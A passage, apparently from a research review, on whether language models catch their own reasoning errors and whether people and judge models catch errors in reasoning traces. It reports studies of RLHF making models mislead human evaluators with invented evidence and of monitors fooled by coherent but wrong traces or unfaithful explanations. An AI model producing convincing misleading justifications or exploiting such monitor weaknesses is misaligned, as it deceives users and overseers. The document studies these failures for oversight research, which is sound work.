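Kang and colleagues also trained two smaller models on correct traces cut off after anywhere from one to six answers, keeping the total amount of training text equal. Traces with more answers contained more checking. Models trained on traces with six answers scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for only 0.3.

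Even so, the checks at the end have some value. When Kang and colleagues stopped the reasoning once a few plausible answers had appeared, the models used 24.5% fewer tokens but lost up to 2.9 points of accuracy.

### How a model can pass a sum it could do correctly

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied the internal workings of four small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) as they judged very simple arithmetic. Typically, a model read a problem with a solution such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", then completed a sentence about the solution with a word such as "valid" or "invalid".

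The researchers put the wrong number in the sum, in the final answer, or in both. When only one was wrong, so that the sum came to 16 but Jane still had 13 apples, or the other way round, the models could often detect the mistake. The weakest, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, got about 60% of the pairs of faulty and correct solutions right, and a version trained on mathematics got about 99% right. When both numbers were 16, Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to 12.39%, and the other models also had serious difficulty. Yet all four models gave the right result every time when they had to complete the sum themselves.

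The reason appears to be that the models compared the two numbers with each other instead of with the true sum. Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the verdict to "consistency heads", attention heads mostly in the middle layers that respond when the digits in the sum match those in the final sentence. When the error appeared in both places, replacing the activations of six of these heads with those from a solution where the numbers disagreed usually let Qwen-2.5-1.5B detect it. Replacing six other heads did not have this effect.

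A linear probe could recover the correct sum only from activations in the later layers, after the comparison had taken place, which helped explain why the model didn't use its own arithmetic. When the researchers copied activations from layer 22 back into layer 1, the model's accuracy in detecting the repeated errors improved by around 81%.

This may explain why some checks approve any set of matching numbers. It applies most directly when the model gives its verdict in a single word, because a model that wrote the sum out again would have the correct result in its text before giving its verdict. It doesn't explain GPT-4o's mistake, because GPT-4o detected that its two numbers disagreed.

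Larger models can take a similar shortcut when they have a reference answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), when a monitoring model was given the correct answer, it flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer traces it had previously passed, but only 18.0% of those that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

### Errors in a model's own words

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether a model treats an error differently when it appears in its own reply. In one of the simplest cases, the question was what 1 + 1 equals, and either the user's message or the start of the model's reply stated, in the same words, that the answer is 3. The other tests used faulty solutions to mathematics problems, some taken from real model outputs.

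Tsui measured the difference with this ratio:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply / accuracy when it is in the user's message)

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. At that average, a model that recovered from 80% of the errors in a user's message would recover from about 28% of the same errors in its own reply. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

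Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so in many cases the models evidently had the knowledge they needed to correct it. Tsui blames the blind spot on their training data. In five datasets used to train models without long reasoning, the typical example contained no words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two large datasets of reasoning traces, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

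Part of the effect has a simpler cause, though. When the error is in the user's message, the model has to write a new reply, but when the model's own reply already contains a complete answer, it can just stop, as it did in the 1 + 1 example. "Wait" makes stopping unnatural, so it may work partly by forcing the model to continue. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of whose words contain the error from the effect of where those words appear in the conversation.

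The planted errors were also easier for the models to catch than their real ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Many of the rest may come from gaps in the models' knowledge. In the snowballing experiment, by contrast, GPT-4 only had to judge one specific false claim at a time.

### One's own work and another model's

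If a model misses its own errors because its knowledge is faulty, a different model should be better at catching them. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared self-checking with checking by other models, using 37 models and nine benchmarks that ranged from Sudoku to social science. Each model judged its own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families.

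Their main measure is verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all the solver's answers that are right

In the invented example, the check with a recall of 0.5 has a gain of about 8.4 percentage points, because 88.4% of the accepted answers are right instead of 80%. With a recall of 0.1, the gain is 0.9 points. The gain estimates how much accuracy would rise if the solver kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. Lu and colleagues ran that procedure with 144 pairs of models, and the gain predicted the actual improvement well when the solver had up to ten attempts.

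Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model from another family check them. Better solvers were generally more accurate checkers, but they were also more likely to accept wrong answers that they or a related model had produced. Lu and colleagues also found that checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's.

Training for reasoning widened this difference. It raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy at solving problems by 35.4 points on average and made them better at checking other families' solutions, but reduced what they gained from checking their own. One plausible explanation is that they had already checked their work while solving the problem, and an error that survives one check is more likely to survive the next. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from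 the DeepSeek family, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

These results don't by themselves show favouritism, because some checkers may accept almost anything and some models may make more convincing errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) adjusted for both factors in a study of six models checking answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when it had produced the answer itself. At those odds ratios, a model that accepted half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

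Even an impartial model could catch fewer of its own errors than of other models' errors, because the other models' errors include some on questions it can answer, while its own are all on questions it got wrong. The cause makes little difference to an overseer, since either way a model's approval of its own answer is weaker evidence than an unrelated model's approval.

### Looking for the first faulty step

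Samanta and colleagues measured both recall and specificity for eight open models on six benchmarks of mathematics, science and common sense. In one version of the check, the model reviewed its full solution. In the other, it first wrote questions about the facts and calculations that the solution relied on, then answered each one without seeing the solution, and finally judged the solution against those answers. These are the results for the first check of each answer, for six of the models and for all eight together:

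| Model | Recall, full review | Recall, separate questions | Specificity, full review | Specificity, separate questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3B | 77% | 54% | 43% | 76% |
| Llama 70B | 42% | 43% | 91% | 93% |
| Qwen 7B | 15% | 35% | 95% | 90% |
| Qwen 14B | 21% | 52% | 97% | 90% |
| Qwen 32B | 43% | 46% | 95% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 85% | 92% | 96% |
| All eight models | 55% | 59% | 89% | 89% |

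The smallest Llama model had the second-highest recall in this table under full review, but only because it flagged more than half of all answers. Qwen 14B, by contrast, passed almost every answer. Hiding the solution while the model answered the questions more than doubled Qwen 14B's recall, but helped the bigger Qwen and Llama models much less.

A model that detects a wrong answer still has to repair it. In another experiment, Samanta and colleagues had the models write their solutions one short step at a time, to make errors easier to locate. They then told the models which answers were wrong and asked them to find the first faulty step. The program deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from there, with up to ten attempts.

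When the deletion removed every faulty step, the model's next attempt was 2.7 times as likely to succeed as when an error remained. With numbered steps, between 36% and 90% of the searches led to the removal of every faulty step, depending on the model. When the researchers joined the same solutions into continuous text and asked the models to quote the error, the range was 17% to 67%. Three frontier models voted on where the first error was, so these percentages depend on their judgement.

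Accuracy rose by 15 to 31 points over all the attempts, but the procedure made it easier for the model to score well. An outside program stopped the model as soon as it reached the right answer, so earlier wrong attempts didn't count against it, and repeated guessing alone would raise accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The comparison between numbered steps and continuous text is fairer because both versions had the same assistance, and numbered steps led to 34% more corrections.

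Without that assistance, the model had to decide for itself when to stop. It checked each answer, revised the ones it had flagged, and checked again. Its specificity, the share of right answers it accepted as right, fell sharply over successive rounds, probably in part because the right answers still being checked were ones it had already rejected. On average, the process corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong.

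The net effect of this procedure depends on how many of the model's initial answers were wrong. At those rates, a model with 20 wrong answers out of 100 would correct about two of them and change about three right answers to wrong ones. The procedure breaks even when roughly 27% of the initial answers are wrong, and most models in this experiment had initial error rates well above that.

A later version of the method passed the model's criticisms on to its next attempt. With separate questions for the check, gpt-oss-120b gained 22.2 points and gpt-oss-20b gained 15.9, while no other model gained more than 3.9. But the gpt-oss models had written their initial solutions with their usual reasoning section left empty. gpt-oss-120b's initial solutions averaged about 500 tokens, while its checks used about 10,000 tokens per problem. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models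 working on the problem at length for the first time.

### When checking pays

There is better evidence for self-checking when the check differs from the work it is checking. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S²R*, compared models that verified an answer by solving the problem again with models that had instructions to verify it without re-solving. An example of the latter would be to substitute a proposed value of *x* back into the equation. In terms of recall and specificity, the first checks on a set of 500 mathematics problems came out as follows:

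| Model | Recall, solving again | Specificity, solving again | Recall, other checks | Specificity, other checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0% | 87.3% | 78.2% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.4% | 90.2% | 70.1% | 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.7% | 91.2% | 68.0% | 82.8% |

Ma and colleagues suggest that when a model solves the problem again, its earlier solution influences it more, so it tends to approve that solution. The other checks caught more errors but rejected more right answers, and they were less accurate overall. If 20 of 100 answers were wrong, then at Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rates, 10.6% of the answers it passed would be wrong if it solved the problems again, compared with 8.8% if it used the other checks. The other checks would also reject about seven more right answers.

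They then trained the models to check and correct themselves. Each training example contained up to three of the model's own wrong attempts, each followed by a check that identified the mistake, and then a correct attempt and a final check. The model learned to write the checks and the correct attempt but not the wrong ones. Training on about 3,100 such examples raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 51.0% to 81.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it further to 84.4%.

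Most of that increase probably doesn't come from checking. The starting model had not been trained to follow instructions, and training it on the same number of ordinary long reasoning traces from a stronger model raised its accuracy to 80.2%. Llama-3.1-8B, which already had instruction training, rose only from 48.0% to 49.6% with the examples, though reinforcement learning raised it to 55.0%. Ma and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning led the Qwen model to correct a larger share of its wrong answers and made it less likely to change right answers to wrong ones.

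The gains also depend on the type of problem. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains on tasks such as Sudoku, where checking a completed grid is much faster than filling it in. Checking is no easier than answering for a question of fact, because a model that doesn't know a country's capital can't confirm it either. Letter counting is closer to a question of fact when a model counts without spelling the word out. Once the model has written out the letters, recounting them is as easy as counting them the first time.

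Feedback from outside the model can be more useful than any of these checks. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten AI agents that carry out computing tasks by typing commands, and so can run their own tests and see the results. The researchers recreated the state of the computer at the point when each agent first had a complete solution, ran the task's official test, and compared the result with the agent's own verdict.

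The agents checked their work in 99.53% of cases. They detected 61.43% of the wrong solutions and accepted 90.25% of the right ones. When they reported an error, they were right 92.65% of the time, but they repaired only about half the errors they correctly identified. Still, the share of tasks solved rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. That is several times the gain Kang and colleagues measured for reflection on mathematics problems, though the tasks are very different and the agents' gain includes the effect of everything they did after their first solution.

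Passing the agents' own tests was still poor evidence that a solution was right, because only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were right. This share was low because the tasks were hard. These averages imply that only about 31% of the first solutions were correct. If 80% had been correct, about 90% of the solutions that passed would have been right, given the same recall and specificity. So an overseer who is told that an agent has tested its work learns little without knowing roughly how often such work is right to begin with.

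Training on a stronger model's corrections also improved the agents' checks. Luo and colleagues let a smaller model produce a solution, then had a stronger model take over, test it and repair any faults. Training on only the stronger model's part raised the smaller models' success rates by 9.74 to 16.85 points. That was 4.49 to 8.61 points more than the gain from training on complete demonstrations by the stronger model, which show it checking only its own solutions.

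*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) proposes training models to state intermediate claims that an external checker, using little compute, can evaluate while the model is still reasoning. For the strawberry question, the model could state the positions of the three r's, and a short program could compare them with the word.

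## Whether readers catch the errors

A model's approval of its own answer is weak evidence that the answer is right, so it matters whether a reader would notice a mistake. A reader may miss a contradiction that attentive reading would catch, such as when GPT-4o counted three r's and then answered 2. A reader may also accept a coherent trace built on an early mistake, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro's comparison of two novels using a wrong page count. Catching that mistake takes knowledge that the trace doesn't supply.

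In a survey for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine users of reasoning models said they reviewed traces sometimes or often. But the researchers chose these nine for their experience, and ordinary users may review traces much less often.

### Looking for a planted error

People can be very good at finding errors in short traces when they know they should look. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, with about four steps per solution. They then put a single error into some of the solutions, either a miscalculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Each of 50 volunteers from university classes read six solutions to one problem, one in each format, and either picked out the faulty step or reported that there was none. Four of the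 formats show the range:

| Format | Found the faulty step | False alarms | Preferred overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| A plan, then steps | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A general template, then steps | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Plain steps did best on both measures, although slightly more people preferred solutions that began with a plan. Each rate seems to come from just over 20 judgments (95.5% matches 21 out of 22), so small differences between formats mean little. The mix of errors also varied between formats, because the researchers planted errors in the factual problems in only two of them.

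Readers caught errors less often in a larger experiment on moral questions, which often have no clear right answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one case each, consisting of a picture and a short text about a social situation, a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning for that verdict. The researchers took sound reasoning written by GPT-4V and altered some of it to leave out an important step, contradict itself, or include invented details.

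Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar ones:

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
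| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Of the people who read a contradiction, 31% reported no error, even though the researchers had asked them directly. Some of the 69% who did report an error would probably have reported one in any text, as 15.5% did with sound reasoning. Allowing for that, only about 63% of these readers noticed a problem.

People who missed a flaw gave average ratings of 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, nearly the same as those who read sound reasoning. Those who reported a flaw gave 3.30 and 1.99. Noticing an error may lower trust, but people who already disagree with a verdict may also look harder for errors. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the researchers could not control who noticed.

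Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning by adding words such as "definitely" or "might". People reported errors in 50.4% of cases with hedged reasoning, 47.0% with neutral reasoning and 40.5% with confident reasoning. Agreement and trust hardly changed. These averages include cases where the reasoning was sound, so some of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. However, confident wording had its largest effect on reasoning with a missing step.

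### Contradictions without a warning

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to ordinary use, where nobody asks the reader to look for an error. It began with a small study in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. When ChatGPT's first reply was wrong, people ended up agreeing with it in 9 of 13 cases, though some became suspicious when they saw ChatGPT contradict itself.

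In the main experiment, 308 adults in the United States each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers. They had help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time, though the participants didn't know this. Half of Theta's replies included an explanation, and half included links to sources. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

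The researchers asked ChatGPT why each wrong answer was correct. Three of the 12 explanations contradicted the answer they were supposed to support. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Another included the claim that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gave 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs. These rationalized errors are short enough for most readers to check.

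When the explanation contradicted itself, people still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time, even though the text contained enough information to reject it. They agreed 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent, and about 73% of the time on average when there was no explanation. Contradictions therefore reduced reliance on wrong answers, but only to about the level without any explanation.

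This is the closest test of how people respond to rationalized errors, but the contradictions arose by chance in three explanations, so some of the difference may come from those particular questions. The researchers also recorded participants' answers without measuring whether they noticed the contradictions. Nineteen participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when it contradicted itself, but others may have seen the conflict and still trusted the answer more than the figures.

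### Coherent explanations of wrong answers

In the same experiment, when there were no sources, adding an explanation raised participants' agreement with Theta's right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with its wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Participants agreed more with the wrong answers than with the right ones partly because the researchers had chosen questions that people tend to get wrong.

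Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured how often people's acceptance of an answer is misplaced. They call this false trust:

false trust = number of wrong answers judged correct / number of all answers judged correct

They recruited 125 high-school graduates, who each judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Four of the eight answers were wrong. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves, and they paid a bonus for each correct judgment. They divided the participants into five groups of 25:

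| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Complete trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Explanation in favour of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Explanation for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' published figures, all four kinds of explanation lowered false trust below the level for the answer alone, although they write that only the explanation for and against the answer did. The complete trace led people to accept many more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones.

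Readers shown explanations for and against an answer had the lowest false trust, by one percentage point. They also accepted wrong answers least often, seven points below readers shown the answer alone. But each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so chance could easily produce a seven-point difference. The 15-point rise in right answers accepted with a complete trace is less likely to be due to chance.

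This result depends on how many of the answers are wrong, as it does when a model checks its own work. If only one answer in five had been wrong, the same acceptance rates would have given false trust of about 18% for the answer alone and 15% for the complete trace.

People were poor judges of which explanations described the model's reasoning. In 83.0% of cases, they said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the trace. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote that explanation after R1 had answered. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and only 55.8% of their judgments were right.

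The experiment mainly tests whether a coherent trace persuades readers, because most participants couldn't check the science. Some of R1's traces may have contained visible contradictions, but the researchers did not analyse those traces separately.

Readers who can solve the problems may have little to gain from an explanation. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 19 undergraduates who had passed a mathematics and reading test. The students judged answers to competition-style problems, half of them shown with the model's working. They were right 83.6% of the time without the working and 80.9% with it, a difference of four judgments out of 152. This study also doesn't distinguish cases where students missed a contradiction from cases where a mistaken argument persuaded them.

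### Training on human approval

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on tasks where a program could check the answers, but many tasks have no such test. For these, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that a second model, trained on human preferences, predicts people will prefer. If people sometimes approve of convincing wrong answers, RLHF could make such answers more common.

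Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that RLHF made people more likely to accept wrong answers from two small models. In one experiment, 35 people read a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument for that answer. They had three minutes to decide which of two options was correct. They accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers from the model before RLHF and 65.1% after it. When the training used a more general reward, the rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

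In the other experiment, ten students had ten minutes to test and judge a program. They accepted wrong programs 18.3 percentage points more often after the model was trained. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so as a substitute for human approval they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. In both experiments, people approved more outputs after training, though the outputs were hardly more accurate.

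The question-answering experiment is mainly about persuasion. Participants reported that the trained model selected or invented evidence and made consistent but untrue arguments. They had three minutes, which was not long enough to check every claim against a passage of about 5,000 tokens.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found what they describe as major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* says Wen defends the setup as realistic.

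The reviewers accept the general argument that training for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. But the original figures are poor evidence of how strongly ordinary training has this effect.

Zhu and colleagues looked for a similar effect in published models, using three other models as raters. Each rater judged an answer on its own and again with the answering model's justification. The researchers then sorted the answers by whether they were right and whether the rater's first judgment was correct. This gave four groups, and they averaged the rater's accuracy with the justification across the groups:

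*v* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄) / 4

Equal weights prevent a rater from scoring well by accepting everything from a model that is usually right. Random judgments would score 0.5.

The score changed little during training, although the models became much more accurate. In one model, Tulu3.1-8B, justifications for some wrong answers to school word problems became more convincing after training on human preferences. Raters had accepted these answers when they saw no justification. With the justification, they rejected 71.7% of them before that training and 60.2% after it.

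Across seven models, the most accurate ones tended to have the lowest scores. The mistakes they still make may be on questions where errors are harder to see, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that better models argue more persuasively.

### Models as readers

An overseer can also be a model. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* compared a judge model's verdicts with and without access to the answering model's reasoning. The judge had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, with no reasoning of its own.

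On 500 factual questions, Qwen3-8B's answers were correct only 23.2% of the time. When Qwen3-8B judged these answers, it passed 57.8% of them without seeing the reasoning and 88.0% with it. The paper gives the wrong answers accepted as a share of all answers. As a share of the wrong answers alone, they work out as follows:

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, no reasoning | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, reasoning shown | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers, no reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers, reasoning shown |
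|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

Qwen3-8B's reasoning misled the weak judge but helped Claude and DeepSeek reject wrong answers. It also made them more likely to reject right ones. Claude rejected 9% of the right answers without the reasoning and 44% with it.

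DeepSeek's reasoning misled every judge. GPT-4o accepted 17% of DeepSeek's wrong answers when it saw only the answers and 87% when it also saw the reasoning. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looked plausible and well organized even when the answer was wrong. A judge that can find flaws in a weak model's reasoning may be much less useful for checking a stronger one. These judges are no longer the newest models, and they might have done better if they had been able to reason before answering.

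Most of this happens because a coherent argument is persuasive. When Qwen3-8B was asked who the girl is in the music video for Green Day's song "21 Guns", it first placed the song on the wrong album, then produced a plausible story about a fan with connections to the band, and ended with the wrong name. The story is consistent, so a judge that doesn't know the answer has little reason to reject it.

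A judge has more to check in mathematics. On a set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers by Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o accepted one wrong answer without the reasoning and six with it. Qwen3-8B itself accepted 37 wrong answers without the reasoning and 59 with it.

The researchers also tested whether judges respond to how smoothly the reasoning reads. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, into Qwen3-8B's reasoning and left its answers unchanged. The share of answers that GPT-4o passed fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the statements came at the start, but only to 39.2% when they came at the end. GPT-4o's strawberry reply goes wrong near the end, where a judge might pay less attention, but the researchers did not test contradictions in different positions.

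Models are better at noticing contradictions than at resisting coherent arguments, at least when asked to look. Park and colleagues gave six models the same moral cases they had shown to people. The models caught 70% to 94% of the contradictions, depending on the model, but only 30% to 68% of the missing steps. An instruction aimed at missing steps raised their detection to 90%, but it also led the models to wrongly flag half of the sound reasoning.

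### Information from outside the trace

A reader can catch a coherent mistake by checking the trace against something else. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to sources lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% when there was no explanation. With an explanation, agreement was 82.8% without links and 76.9% with them. People opened a link about a quarter of the time. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, versus 24.2% for those who didn't. However, people who check sources may also be more careful in other ways.

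Zhu and colleagues rewrote the justifications instead. Simpler or more structured wording didn't reliably help, and on school word problems it lowered the raters' scores for all three models tested. Adding expressions of doubt where the model seemed unsure made little difference, partly because models often can't detect their own errors.

Two methods that added new information worked better. For mathematics, a model compared the solution with several other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. But an overseer with access to a stronger model could also ask that model for the answer directly.

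## How much assurance shown reasoning gives

A reader who has no stronger model to ask can still treat a trace as evidence about the answer, as a doctor treats a test result. Its value as evidence depends on how often right answers come with such a trace and how often wrong answers do.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. Its trace looks coherent for 95% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, and the remaining traces contain a visible contradiction. With these invented numbers, the answers divide as follows:

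| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coherent trace | 855 | 70 | 92.4% |
| Visible contradiction | 45 | 30 | 60.0% |

Someone who knows the model's record should be 90% confident in an answer before reading the trace. A coherent trace raises that confidence only to about 92%, because most wrong answers have one too. A contradiction in the trace lowers it to 60%.

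The general rule is easier to state in odds:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (share of right answers with such a trace / share of wrong answers with such a trace)

The odds that the answer is right start at 9 to 1. A coherent trace multiplies them by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, which raises them to roughly 12 to 1. A contradiction multiplies them by 0.05/0.30, or one sixth, which lowers them to 1.5 to 1. The answer is still more likely right than wrong, so a contradiction is a reason to check the answer before rejecting it.

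Ovalle and colleagues' results for Llama-3.3-70B are close to this. In English, the model was right 88.6% of the time overall, 89.5% when the trace supported the answer, and 57% when it didn't. The match is only approximate because a trace can support its answer and still contain a contradiction, and because their judge model made mistakes.

### What would change the figures

Each row of this table makes one change to the invented example:

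| Change | Share right if the reader reports no contradiction | Share right if the reader reports one |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 92.4% | 60.0% |
| The reader misses half the contradictions | 91.2% | 60.0% |
| The reader also reports a contradiction in a tenth of coherent traces | 92.4% | 77.9% |
| Training makes the trace coherent for 90% of wrong answers | 90.5% | 81.8% |
| Only half the model's answers are right | 57.6% | 14.3% |
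| Only 20% of wrong answers have a coherent trace | 97.7% | 36.0% |

When a reader misses some contradictions, finding nothing is weaker evidence that the answer is right, but the contradictions they do notice mean as much as before. False alarms weaken the evidence from a reported contradiction and leave the evidence from finding nothing unchanged. Real readers make both mistakes. In Park and colleagues' experiment on moral questions, people reported an error in 69% of the contradictory explanations and 15.5% of the sound ones. A reader with those rates should be 91.5% confident in an answer after finding nothing wrong and 84% confident after reporting an error, so the trace would hardly change their confidence either way.

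Training that removes contradictions from reasoning traces does the most damage if it mainly affects wrong answers. If 95% of wrong answers had a coherent trace, the same share as right answers, a reader could not use coherence to tell right answers from wrong ones. Training that removed half the contradictions from the traces of right and wrong answers alike would do less harm, with the same effect as a reader missing half of them.

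The last row covers tasks where a wrong answer is hard to defend, such as a long calculation in which the reader can check every line. On these tasks, 10% of all answers are wrong, compared with 2.3% of answers that come with a coherent trace. The more easily a model can produce a coherent trace for a wrong answer, the weaker the trace is as evidence.

### Positions on what a trace is worth

Arcuschin and colleagues, who caught models giving the same answer to opposite questions, reach a conclusion similar to that of the first example. They think traces are often more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones, because a trace may leave out something that affected the answer. But they write that most responses remain faithful, and that reading traces is a promising way to monitor models as long as future models have similar architectures.

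They are more worried about systems that generate thousands of solutions and pick the one that looks best. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard problem and 10 are right. A judge that accepts 95% of the right attempts and 5% of the wrong ones will accept 9 or 10 right attempts and about 50 wrong ones, so about 16% of the accepted attempts are right. If the system then picks the most polished of these, it may end up with one of the most misleading.

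In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez, Wu and colleagues, including Arcuschin, consider whether a trace explains how the model reached its answer. They count a trace as faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and it includes every relevant cause. They cite a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model partly relied on something like a lookup table, with features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method is sound and gives the right sum, but it is a poor description of what the model computed.

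*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret a model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medicine. It concludes that chains of thought are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability", but supports still using them to communicate with people, with additional verification. A reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, defends incomplete traces.

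If a reasoning trace must be sound to count as faithful, then a trace that accurately records a model's mistake is not faithful, even though a reader looking for errors would want that trace.

Barez and colleagues also discuss the objection that a trace can be useful without being faithful. A model might copy a diagnosis from similar cases and then justify it from textbook medicine, and a doctor could use that justification to verify the diagnosis. They reply that doctors may come to trust the system too much, and that such explanations can hide systematic bias. The doctor can reasonably rely on the verified diagnosis for this patient, but the bias would matter across many patients, as with the diagnoses where Bürger and colleagues found that the patient's sex had an unmentioned influence.

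In 2025, Kambhampati and colleagues took the stronger position that people should not read intermediate tokens as reasoning at all. One supporting finding, which Barez and colleagues cite, is that models trained on random or corrupted traces performed about as well as models trained on correct ones. This shows that a model can learn to give good answers after writing meaningless steps, but not that the steps are meaningless in a model trained on sensible ones.

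In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) defends the practice of reading a model's reasoning traces. Like Parcalabescu and Frank, nostalgebraist objects that faithfulness tests don't reveal how a model reached its answer. The tests show only whether the answer depends on anything besides the written steps. People leave factors out of their explanations too, so it isn't clear why a model's explanation should include every factor.

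The post argues against corruption tests with a thought experiment. An experimenter asks you what language people speak in Paris, then takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian. You regain control just before the last word of the answer. If you say "French", you are telling the truth, but the test counts you as unfaithful.

The post also compares traces with other methods of interpreting models. Sparse autoencoders, for example, break a model's activations down into simpler features. Researchers have to work out what each feature means from examples, and the features only approximate the original computation. When researchers alter one part of the computation, a later part may compensate. Traces have the same problem, since a model can recover from a corrupted step, but they are in plain language and are part of the computation itself.

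That last point is the post's best argument. When a task takes many steps in sequence, the model can only carry results from one step to the next through the written text. A commenter on the LessWrong post *reasoning models don't always say what they think* is similarly more hopeful about faithful traces when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that traces can be highly informative even when they are "unfaithful".

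But a model doesn't need written steps to guess that "strawberry" has two r's, so the argument gives little assurance about errors that begin with a first guess. Even when a model does need the steps, they may leave out something that influenced the answer, as in the diagnoses that Bürger and colleagues studied.

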